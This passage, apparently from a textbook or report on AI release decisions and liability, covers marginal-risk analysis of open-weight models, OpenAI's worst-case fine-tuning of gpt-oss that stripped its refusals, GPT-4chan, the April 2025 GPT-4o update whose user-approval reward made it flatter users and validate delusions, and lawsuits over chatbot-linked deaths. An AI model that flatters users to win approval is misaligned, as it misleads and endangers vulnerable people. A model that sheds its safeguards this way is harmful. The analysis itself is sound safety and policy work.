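3. **Examine the existing defences.** Email services and operating systems block many phishing messages, whether a person or a machine wrote them.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** The question is whether the open model gets more messages past those defences, or deceives more of the people who read them. The analyst should also compare it with a closed model, whose safeguards sometimes fail.
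5. **Consider how defenders could respond.** They might improve their filters, perhaps with the same open model.
6. **State the assumptions.** One might be that writing the emails is a large part of the gang's costs. If finding victims and moving the money cost far more, cheaper writing changes little.

The result can depend on the comparison chosen in the fourth step. Suppose a gang sends 100,000 standard emails, filters stop 98% of them, and 1% of the people who receive the rest pay, which makes 20 victims. With a closed model, the gang writes personal messages, 3% pay, and there are 60 victims. With an open model, no company can close the gang's accounts, so it sends 120,000 personal messages and there are 72 victims. The open model then adds 52 victims compared with having no language models, but only 12 compared with having closed models.

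Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven published studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. The phishing study described the threat clearly but did not examine whether AI-written emails get past existing filters. Nobody had measured the danger, so these gaps don't show that it was small.

The method does not always favour release. Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk from open image generators, because people can adapt them to make sexual pictures of a particular person far more easily than with Photoshop. Such pictures have already hurt people. For software that finds security flaws, they judged the added risk to be low, partly because defenders had similar tools. But this judgement covered the models of early 2024, and they said such assessments must change as models improve.

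They also acknowledged that the method is not a complete way to decide on a release. It does not weigh risks against benefits, and it cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of. Unforeseen dangers matter more for open models, since a developer that discovers one after release cannot withdraw the model.

### Small additions

Judging releases by their marginal risk has the weakness already seen with GPT-2, that small increases can add up to a large one. With open models, the increases come from different companies. If ten successive releases each raise the risk of some harm by 10%, the risk grows by a factor of 1.1^10, or about 2.6, although every developer could truthfully say that its own model added little.

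One reply is that defences improve between releases, so the risks added by each model do not simply accumulate. Banks and email services have time to adapt to each model before a slightly better one arrives, whereas a single large jump in capability would give them no time. This argument is reasonable for phishing, where filters can improve every week. It is much weaker for biological weapons, because vaccines and laboratory controls take years to develop and one successful attack could kill a great many people.

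A better reply is to add a fixed limit. The developer still asks what its model adds, but does not publish the model if it crosses a set level of danger. The limit has to hold even when a rival has already crossed it, or it becomes another comparison that shifts with what rivals release. The rule is hard to keep, because a company that follows it alone loses customers and may prevent very little harm.

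### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models called gpt-oss, its first open language models since GPT-2. Developers of open models had usually tested how often the finished model refused dangerous requests, which tells them little about what happens once somebody has altered it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI instead altered the larger model before release to see how dangerous it could become.

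OpenAI's staff imagined an attacker who had technical skill, specialised data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they first trained the model to stop refusing. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, with no loss of general ability. They then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They did not try this for self-improvement, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from dangerous there.

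OpenAI compared the result with its closed model o3 and with three open models, DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3. It also had a fixed limit, the "High" capability level in its safety framework, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level.

In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the others. It was generally the strongest of the open models, though often by a small margin. The results were less reassuring on tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. On average, the altered model scored about the same as o3 on these tests and 3 to 5 points higher than R1. It still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In cybersecurity, it did no better than o3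 on any test, and neither model could complete a simulated attack on a computer network without hints.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capability already available but did not significantly advance it. This conclusion contributed to the decision to release the model. They also reported that a precaution seemed to have failed. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology material in the training data, yet gpt-oss was about as good at biology as a similar model trained on the full amount.

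OpenAI's test of gpt-oss improved on counting refusals, but it may have underestimated the worst case. OpenAI used fairly simple tools and small datasets, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that other attackers might get more out of the model. They did not alter the rival open models in the same way, which had the opposite effect of making gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. The comparison with o3 is more doubtful, because a criminal who tricks o3 into helping can lose access the next day, which cannot happen with gpt-oss.

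*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues more broadly that such comparisons cannot settle how much harm a model will do later, because people keep adapting it after release. Newer models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes the results less trustworthy. Wallace and colleagues themselves warned that a series of open releases could gradually reach a dangerous level without any one of them standing out. They expected that even small open models might reach "High" if progress continued.

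### Chinese models

All three open models in OpenAI's comparison came from Chinese companies. DeepSeek had published R1's weights in January 2025 with a paper that reported its scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge but did not try to estimate what a hostile expert could train it to do. The 2026 framework uses R1 as an example of what a comparison at release can miss. Better reasoning makes a model's harmful advice more practical if users can trick it into helping them, and further training can weaken its safeguards. DeepSeek acknowledged both problems in Nature in September 2025, eight months after it released the weights.

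A company that tests very little can therefore lower the measured risk of everyone else's releases. Once R1 was public, OpenAI could correctly say that gpt-oss added little to what was already available. DeepSeek can make the same argument whenever an American company publishes a stronger model.

Meta has used Chinese competition as an argument for openness. Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that by the summer of 2026, Meta had spent a year mixing open and closed releases. In August 2026, Meta published a set of small open models with an essay by Zuckerberg, who argued that the United States should respond to Chinese open models by making better ones, and that restricting foreign models would not work. In October, it released the weights of a much larger model, which Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes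 as having 816 billion parameters. The model came with software support for further training, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026).

Zuckerberg may well be right that the United States needs strong open models of its own, but having an American supplier does not make an open model harder to misuse. A criminal can download either country's models, and more competition between the two countries probably means that stronger models appear sooner.

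### When a stranger alters the model

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a YouTube channel, presented GPT-4chan, which he had made by further training an open model on millions of posts from /pol/, a 4chan board known for racism and extremism. The open model, GPT-J, came from EleutherAI, a volunteer research group. GPT-4chan wrote convincingly in the style of the board. Kilcher let it post there by itself without telling the other users that it was a machine, and put it on Hugging Face for others to download. Hugging Face first restricted access and then disabled it. More than 300 people signed a petition condemning what Kilcher had done.

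Kilcher bears most of the responsibility. He chose the hateful text, knew what it would teach the model, and decided to release the bot on people who had not agreed to take part. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, count modifying a model at any stage as developing it. On that definition, someone who retrains an open model becomes a developer and should make their own release decision, with the same duty as the original developer to consider the possible consequences.

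EleutherAI bears a smaller share of the responsibility, though the alteration was foreseeable. Three years earlier, the Middlebury researchers had trained GPT-2 to write extremist propaganda, so anyone publishing a stronger model could expect somebody to do the same. That does not mean EleutherAI should have kept GPT-J private. The board was already full of such posts, which people wrote for free, so the marginal risk of this misuse was low. EleutherAI also had no easy precaution, since Kilcher's training would have removed any safeguards.

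Hugging Face knew less than Kilcher at first, but unlike EleutherAI, it could stop distributing the altered model without taking GPT-J away from everyone else. A host cannot examine every upload closely, so it seems fair to judge it mainly by what it does once it learns of a problem. Hugging Face acted quickly, though it could not delete the copies people had already downloaded.

Someone who downloaded GPT-4chan and used it to harass a particular person would be responsible for that harassment, and Kilcher would share the blame because he supplied a tool made for producing abuse. Dennis Thompson's point about many hands applies here, since the user's guilt does not absolve the people who made the harm easier. EleutherAI would bear less responsibility because the underlying model it published had thousands of ordinary uses.

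A court would probably not have held anyone liable for the posts. A negligence claim requires a legally recognised kind of damage, and offensive messages on a forum where such messages are common are unlikely to qualify. If an altered model did cause a physical injury, the original developer would argue that someone else had changed it. The traditional American rule makes a seller strictly liable only for a product that reaches the user "without substantial change", and retraining looks like a substantial change. The injured person could reply that the developer published the weights so that people could change them, and knew how easily the safeguards could be removed.

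That answer is fairly strong for a company such as Meta, which supplies tools for further training, but it shows only that the alteration was foreseeable. The injured person would still have to name something the developer should have done differently. After gpt-oss, they could argue that the developer should have tested an altered version before release. If the test showed that a modestly funded attacker could make the model seriously dangerous, releasing the model anyway would be hard to defend.

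Responsibility for ordinary safety work is less clear. Kapoor and colleagues found no established norms for dividing it between the developer of an open model and the companies that build on it, so each may assume the other has done it. They recommend that developers say which precautions they have taken and which they leave to others. This would help a small firm that adapts an open model for a customer service chatbot and wrongly believes the original safeguards still work. It would not help against fraudsters. If a fraudster is anonymous, abroad or penniless, the victim would have good reason to sue the developer, as the only party who can be found and can pay, but a developer is not negligent just because it can pay.

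## GPT-4o in 2024 and 2025: an update that flattered its users

On 13 May 2024, OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handled text, images and speech and became the default in ChatGPT. OpenAI kept the weights private. In April 2025, it released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, then withdrew the update within days. Critics have faulted both the original launch and the update.

### A week of tests

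Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had talked to GPT-4o about killing himself. In their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), they allege that Sam Altman moved up the launch to beat a Google event on 14 May, that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red-teaming.

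The Washington Post also reported the one-week figure in July 2024. Three people told the Post that staff had felt pressured to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before those tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. A member of the testing team agreed that the timing was "squeezed" but said that a week was enough to finish. The team had rehearsed in the preceding weeks, and managers had agreed to launch an earlier, tested version if the tests found anything alarming. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners".

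The Post's report therefore supports the allegation that OpenAI rushed the tests into a week, but those tests were for a different kind of harm. Staff expected GPT-4o to pass them, and it did. OpenAI rated the model low risk for biology, cybersecurity and autonomy, and medium for persuasion.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which reports the model's safety tests and known risks, describes a longer effort. More than 100 outsiders tried to make the model misbehave between early March and late June 2024. They tested many subjects, including self-harm and people's tendency to treat the model as human. But much of this work concerned the voice feature, which OpenAI released later, and some of it took place after the text version was public.

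OpenAI said in its answer to the lawsuit that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before release, according to NBC News's *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* (2025). The Raines allege that OpenAI's tests consisted almost entirely of single questions, and cite later OpenAI figures in which GPT-4o scored 100% on a self-harm test of that type and 73.5% on one with longer exchanges. Both sides could be right, since a model can pass thorough tests that don't resemble the conversations people have with it. The outside testers did hold longer conversations, but OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most*, published the day the Raines sued, that its safeguards could break down over a long exchange.

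The launch seems to have been rushed, but a few more weeks might not have helped, because longer biology and hacking tests would have revealed nothing about flattery.

### How training produced a flatterer

By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company makes these updates and what went wrong with the one released on 25 April. As with the original ChatGPT, the last stage of training steers the model towards answers that score well. The score combines several reward signals, which may measure whether an answer is correct, is safe, follows OpenAI's written rules or pleases users. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts.

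The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable to try, since a thumbs-down usually means that an answer went wrong, but people also like to hear that they are right. OpenAI concluded that the new signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its user when it should not.

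An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks whether to open a café that serves soggy cereal. The main signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the user-approval signal scores them 0.4 and 0.9. Each answer's total score is a weighted average of these two scores.

| Weight on user approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
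| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The flattering answer scores highest once user approval makes up more than 37.5% of the total score. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting a model that flatters users, and a developer that gradually raises the weight on approval may see little change until it passes that point. OpenAI has not published the scoring weights it actually used.

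Users also rate an answer right after reading it, long before the café fails. They may be delighted with a reply that confirms a delusion. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the general problem as models exploiting quirks in the people who judge them instead of giving better answers.

Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may not have been the only cause of the flattery. OpenAI had also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and given it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model too flattering. Testing each change separately would not have revealed such a combined effect.

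### What each check showed

OpenAI put the finished update through four kinds of check.

| Check | What OpenAI looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Ability in mathematics, coding and chat, and personality, on fixed sets of questions | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly help for malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the launch |
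| Expert testing | Whether the model felt right to experienced staff who talked to it | Some said that it felt slightly off |
| A/B test | Whether a small group of users liked it better than the existing version | They seemed to |

OpenAI's pre-launch tests did not measure sycophancy, which its models were supposed to avoid under the company's own rules, or emotional reliance, which the company was already researching. Its rival Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

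According to the employees, engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. One of these, known as HH, did best in the A/B test. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected that HH prolonged conversations too readily and praised users extravagantly.

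The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, staff had named the problem before the launch. In both accounts, the people whose job was to judge the model's manner thought something was wrong, and managers launched it because users liked it, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

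The A/B result deserved less weight than OpenAI gave it. OpenAI had partly trained the update to win users' approval, so the update was likely to score well on a test of that approval whether or not the model had improved. The expert testers were the only check that neither measured users' approval nor relied on a fixed list of questions.

OpenAI finished releasing the HH update on Friday 25 April, and users began complaining immediately. When one user mockingly proposed a soggy cereal café, the chatbot replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI also found that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday 28 April, it began restoring the previous version of the model, a process that took about a day.

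The previous version, GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Altman had posted that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. But GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains. Returning to GG was also a release decision, and in one way it is harder to defend than the launch of HH. GG was less sycophantic than HH, but this time OpenAI knew about the problem before releasing the model to hundreds of millions of people.

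### Why a small test misses rare harm

Even an A/B test that looked for harm would probably have missed the worst of it. Suppose that an update seriously harms one user in 100,000 and that a company tries it on 50,000 people. (Both figures are invented, as OpenAI said only that its test group was small.) The chance that the test contains no case at all is:

(1 − 1/100,000)^50,000 ≈ 0.61

The company therefore has about a 61% chance of seeing no cases. If it then releases the update to 500 million people, it should expect about 5,000 cases. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case before release, it would need to test the update on about 300,000 people.

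The company could learn little from one case, because some people have a crisis in any given month whatever software they use. If one user in 100,000 would have a crisis with the old version and two in 100,000 with the new one, then by a standard calculation the company would need more than two million people on each version to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Some of the harm also takes longer to develop than a test lasts.

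A developer can avoid much of this problem by testing for the behaviour that leads to the harm. Flattery from HH was common enough for users to notice within hours, even though crises may be rare. A tester could have given the model 200 bad business plans and counted how many it praised, then done the same with imagined conspiracies. Such a test is cheap, so by the reasoning in Hand's formula, it would have been worth running even if OpenAI had thought serious harm very unlikely.

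### What OpenAI knew beforehand

Some OpenAI staff had worried about emotional reliance since 2020, when the companion app Replika was using the company's models through the API. Many Replika users fell in love with their chatbots, and some wrote that they needed them to manage depression or suicidal thoughts. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She had tested how the technology handled questions about suicide and eating disorders, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Her tests came a year before DeepMind's researchers published their example of an anxious user and a chatbot posing as a therapist.

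More signs appeared in 2024, when people testing GPT-4o's voice told it "I'll miss you" as the tests ended. OpenAI quoted a similar remark in the system card, called such cases apparently benign and said it would study emotional reliance further. It did so with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), warned weeks before the April update that a model might use sycophancy to win better ratings from users, which is close to what happened with that update.

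In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received odd emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them in a way no human had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, the company's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of suicidal thinking or psychosis.

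These warnings show OpenAI knew that users can become dependent on a chatbot and that models can learn to please users, which is probably enough for the harm to count as foreseeable. But most of the warnings concerned companion apps and voices, so they don't establish that anyone expected this particular update to harm people.

### Evidence on reliance and distress

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best experiment from this period, a four-week trial that OpenAI ran with MIT in late 2024. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice versions of ChatGPT and gave them different instructions about how to use it. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. The assigned conditions made no significant difference, but the people who chose to use ChatGPT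 most had the worst outcomes.

This does not establish that heavy use made them worse off. The researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, and people may turn to a chatbot because they are already lonely. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so there is no way to tell how they would have felt without it. The trial also took place months before the April update.

Alongside the trial, Phang and colleagues used software to look for emotional content in more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. Most people used the chatbot in a fairly neutral way, so an average over all users would hide the small group of heavy users who accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations.

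Later research has not settled the question. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a randomised study of 296 new university students who texted a stranger, talked to a supportive chatbot or wrote a one-sentence diary entry each day. After two weeks, only those who had texted a stranger were less lonely, and the chatbot did no more for loneliness than the diary. According to 404 Media, the same laboratory followed more than 2,000 people for a year and found that those who reported more chatbot use were lonelier, but that study again does not show whether the chatbot use or the loneliness came first.

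In October 2025, OpenAI published its own figures on distress in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. The numbers of people are based on an assumed 800 million weekly users, the total around that time.

| Possible sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
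| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, and OpenAI warned that small changes in method could alter the figures considerably. If its software wrongly flagged one user in 2,500 for psychosis or mania, false alarms would make up more than half of the first row. The software will also have missed people who gave no clear sign.

More importantly, these are counts of people in distress who used ChatGPT, and they do not show that ChatGPT caused the distress. In any group of 800 million people, many will be suicidal or psychotic. To measure the model's effect, researchers would need to compare similar people who used different versions, or none. OpenAI could compare conversations from the weeks before, during and after HH, but HH was fully available for only about three days, and conversations end when a person is hospitalised or dies. GG was in use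 for much longer, so it would be a better version to study.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Journalists look for such cases, so the number doesn't measure how common they are. Saved conversations can establish what the model told a person and when, but not what the person would have done otherwise, which is a central dispute in the Raine case. OpenAI argues that Adam Raine had been suicidal for years before using ChatGPT and that the chatbot urged him to seek help more than 100 times, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports. Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the release of HH, so that update cannot have contributed to his death. His parents' allegations concern GPT-4o before that update.

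There is firmer evidence that OpenAI could have made the model safer. In October 2025, OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists compare answers from GPT-4o with those from an updated version of GPT-5, which had replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August. In difficult conversations, the updated GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesirable answers about psychosis and similar emergencies, 52% fewer about suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer to users who seemed emotionally reliant on AI. OpenAI chose the conversations and defined what counted as undesirable, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Even so, the differences are large, though nobody has measured how many crises the change prevented.

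### Retirement and promises

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Some users protested that they had lost a friend, and OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, though software developers could still use the model through the API. By then only 0.1% of ChatGPT users chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), but this could still mean hundreds of thousands of people. Some of them began building their own versions, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

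The protests show that withdrawing a hosted model has drawbacks too. OpenAI (2026) said that some subscribers had needed more time to move creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's style. A person who relies on a chatbot may suffer when it disappears, which is a reason to withdraw such a model gradually and to avoid creating that reliance.

After the April update, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or personality flaws, as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would give more weight to its expert testers, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and publish the known limitations of even small updates.

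OpenAI kept some of these promises, though slowly. GPT-5 was less inclined to validate its users and pushed back against delusions. A team of psychiatrists at Stanford University and the non-profit Common Sense Media judged it safer than GPT-4o, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. In October 2025, nearly six months after the update, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for future models and published scores in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*.

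In those tests, the August version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted in only 27% of the mental health conversations and 50% of those about emotional reliance, compared with 92% and 97% for the October version. OpenAI had deliberately chosen hard cases, so the model would have done better in ordinary conversations. But OpenAI had released the August version as its new default model without these tests, three months after promising to treat such behaviour as a possible reason to stop a launch.

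OpenAI also remained under commercial pressure. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. An attached memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. OpenAI says it wants "healthy engagement" and that people return to a product because it is useful. Usefulness may often be the reason, but HH also increased how often people returned.

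OpenAI's promise to stop a launch if testers judge against it, even when users prefer the new model, is the one that would have changed the April decision. Outsiders can hardly check whether OpenAI keeps this promise, because it does not have to announce updates it decides not to release.

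## Lawsuits over deaths and injuries linked to chatbots

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records that outsiders would otherwise never see, such as test schedules and messages between managers. Since October 2024, families, injured users and state governments have sued chatbot developers over suicides, killings and bad medical advice. By December 2026, judges had ruled on whether some of these suits could go ahead, but no jury appears to have decided whether a developer was at fault.

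### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app where people chat with invented characters. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, along with its two founders and Google, their former employer. She alleged that he had fallen in love with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character and that its replies encouraged him to die.

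Garcia's claims against Google go back to 2021. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman recounts her allegation that Google chose that year not to launch a model from Character.AI's future founders, after employees warned that users might read too much meaning into its words. The founders left Google and built Character.AI. Google later provided cloud computing, licensed the technology and hired back key engineers.

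The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether they would support a legal claim. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway dismissed a claim of intentionally inflicting emotional distress but let most of the others proceed. She ruled that the defendants owed users a duty of care because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that they could control.

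Conway also let Garcia try to prove that Google had supplied a defective component and knowingly helped to distribute a defective product. The judge relied partly on the employees' warnings. A decision to hold a model back can therefore become evidence of what a company knew if the technology reaches the public some other way. Goldman objects that Google or Character Technologies may have dealt with the problem after 2021, a possibility the judge could not consider so early in the case.

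*When Chatbots Talk*, from the newsletter midwesterncitizen, reports that the case has since settled, along with similar suits in Florida, New York, Colorado and Texas. The plaintiffs therefore did not have to prove their allegations. Conway's ruling does not bind other judges, though lawyers can still cite it.

### The suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. They sued OpenAI, Sam Altman, and ten employees and ten investors whose names they did not yet know. They made seven claims, including design defect, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death, and asked for damages and an order requiring better safeguards.

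More suits followed that autumn, and several plaintiffs asked for a single judge to manage them all. OpenAI supported the request and the Raines opposed it, according to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). On 3 February 2026, a judge granted the request for twelve cases as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, JCCP 5431. Each family keeps its own case, but one judge handles the shared legal questions before trial. The order also paused OpenAI's challenges to the claims until that judge took over. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman by 1 December 2026.

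In Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, the plaintiffs' lawyers originally said the coordinated suits were about GPT-4o. One of the newest suits must involve a later model. It concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, two months after OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. His father alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death in conversations about Stoic philosophy. By then OpenAI had published its own figures on suicidal users, so it would struggle to argue that it could not foresee the danger. It had also made its models safer, which may help it show that it took reasonable care.

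Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Both estates allege that the chatbot fed his delusions. The executor of Adams's estate sued in state court, and Soelberg's estate sued in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the federal suit because it overlapped with the state one. Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, ruling only on whether the two cases could run side by side, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

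In Florida, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. Other plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT gave bad medical advice. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that it drew up a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive, as Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports. A pastor alleges that ChatGPT led him to put off treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.

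| Suit | Furthest stage known by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| *Garcia* | Judge let most claims proceed in May 2025; reportedly settled |
| *Raine* and 32 other coordinated California suits | Filed; awaiting rulings on the shared legal questions |
| Soelberg's estate, in federal court | Judge refused to dismiss or pause the suit; no ruling on fault |
| Florida State University shooting | OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss the suit |
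| Florida and eight other states | Filed in June and October 2026 |

### Product or service

If ChatGPT is a product, the families can use strict liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product even if it was careful. If it is a service, they have to prove that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. Character Technologies made the same argument about its own chatbot in *Garcia*. *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) quotes the company's motion, which also argued that product law does not cover "intangible content and ideas".

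Conway treated Character.AI as a product for Garcia's complaints about the app's design, such as its lack of age checks and its characters' human mannerisms, but not for those about the ideas the characters expressed. Goldman calls this distinction illusory because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does.

The objection is strongest for sycophancy, which shows only in what a model writes. It is weaker for an age check or a rule that ends dangerous conversations, since a developer can add either without favouring any idea. The medical suits probably fall outside product liability under Conway's distinction. In 1991, a federal appeals court ruled that two people poisoned by wild mushrooms could not sue the publisher of the guidebook they had relied on under product liability law, because that law covers the physical book and not the information in it. A bad medication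 schedule from a chatbot seems similar to a bad mushroom guide, except that the chatbot writes it for one particular person.

Judges in California have already disagreed about whether social media platforms are products. In October 2023, a judge in Los Angeles ruled that they were not, but allowed negligence claims against the platforms to continue. A month later, a federal judge in northern California ruled that some of the platforms' features were close enough to products. Judge Schulman does not have to follow either ruling. Even if OpenAI wins this argument, the negligence claims may well survive. They would direct more attention to the release decision, because jurors would judge what the company knew and did before releasing the product rather than the finished product itself, as they would under strict liability.

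### Free speech and Section 230

Character Technologies' main defence was the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In a motion quoted in AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, the company argued that courts had consistently dismissed suits blaming media companies for harmful speech, including some over suicides. Earlier plaintiffs had sued over songs, films and video games. The company also argued that its users had a right to receive what the characters wrote.

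Conway accepted that the company could defend its users' rights but was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. She wanted the defendants to explain how a chatbot's words resemble films or games, which communicate ideas that people chose to express. She cited a Supreme Court opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice when a company leaves its decisions to a language model.

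Goldman thinks the ruling is plainly wrong, because speech means stringing words together, and that the real question is who the speaker is. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, argues in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that a model's output carries its developer's expression. Goldman is probably right that the words are speech, but this would not settle the cases. In 2019, the highest court in Massachusetts rejected Michelle Carter's free-speech defence and upheld her manslaughter conviction for pressing her boyfriend by phone and text message to kill himself. Her case differs from Adam Raine's because she meant what she wrote, whereas nobody at OpenAI chose the words that Raine read.

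Goldman also argues that the First Amendment bars the government from requiring age checks online, so an app cannot be defective for lacking them. The Supreme Court weakened that argument a month after the *Garcia* ruling by upholding a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of material that someone else provided, so people who sue social media companies over users' posts usually lose. A chatbot's answer is different because the developer's own model writes it. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the Daily Journal that Section 230 does not apply because OpenAI is the publisher of ChatGPT's output. A developer could reply that the model only recombines other people's text, but that seems weak when the model composes a new message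 for one user.

Even companies that host other people's posts have lost the Section 230 defence when plaintiffs challenged the design of their services. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reports that a California judge rejected the defence in November 2025 and sent three cases about young users' mental health to trial.

The two defences are also hard to combine. If OpenAI calls ChatGPT's answers its own speech, it can claim First Amendment protection but can hardly argue that someone else provided them. Goldman notes that Character Technologies avoided this problem by relying on its users' right to listen, so it did not have to say who was speaking.

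### The Raine case, element by element

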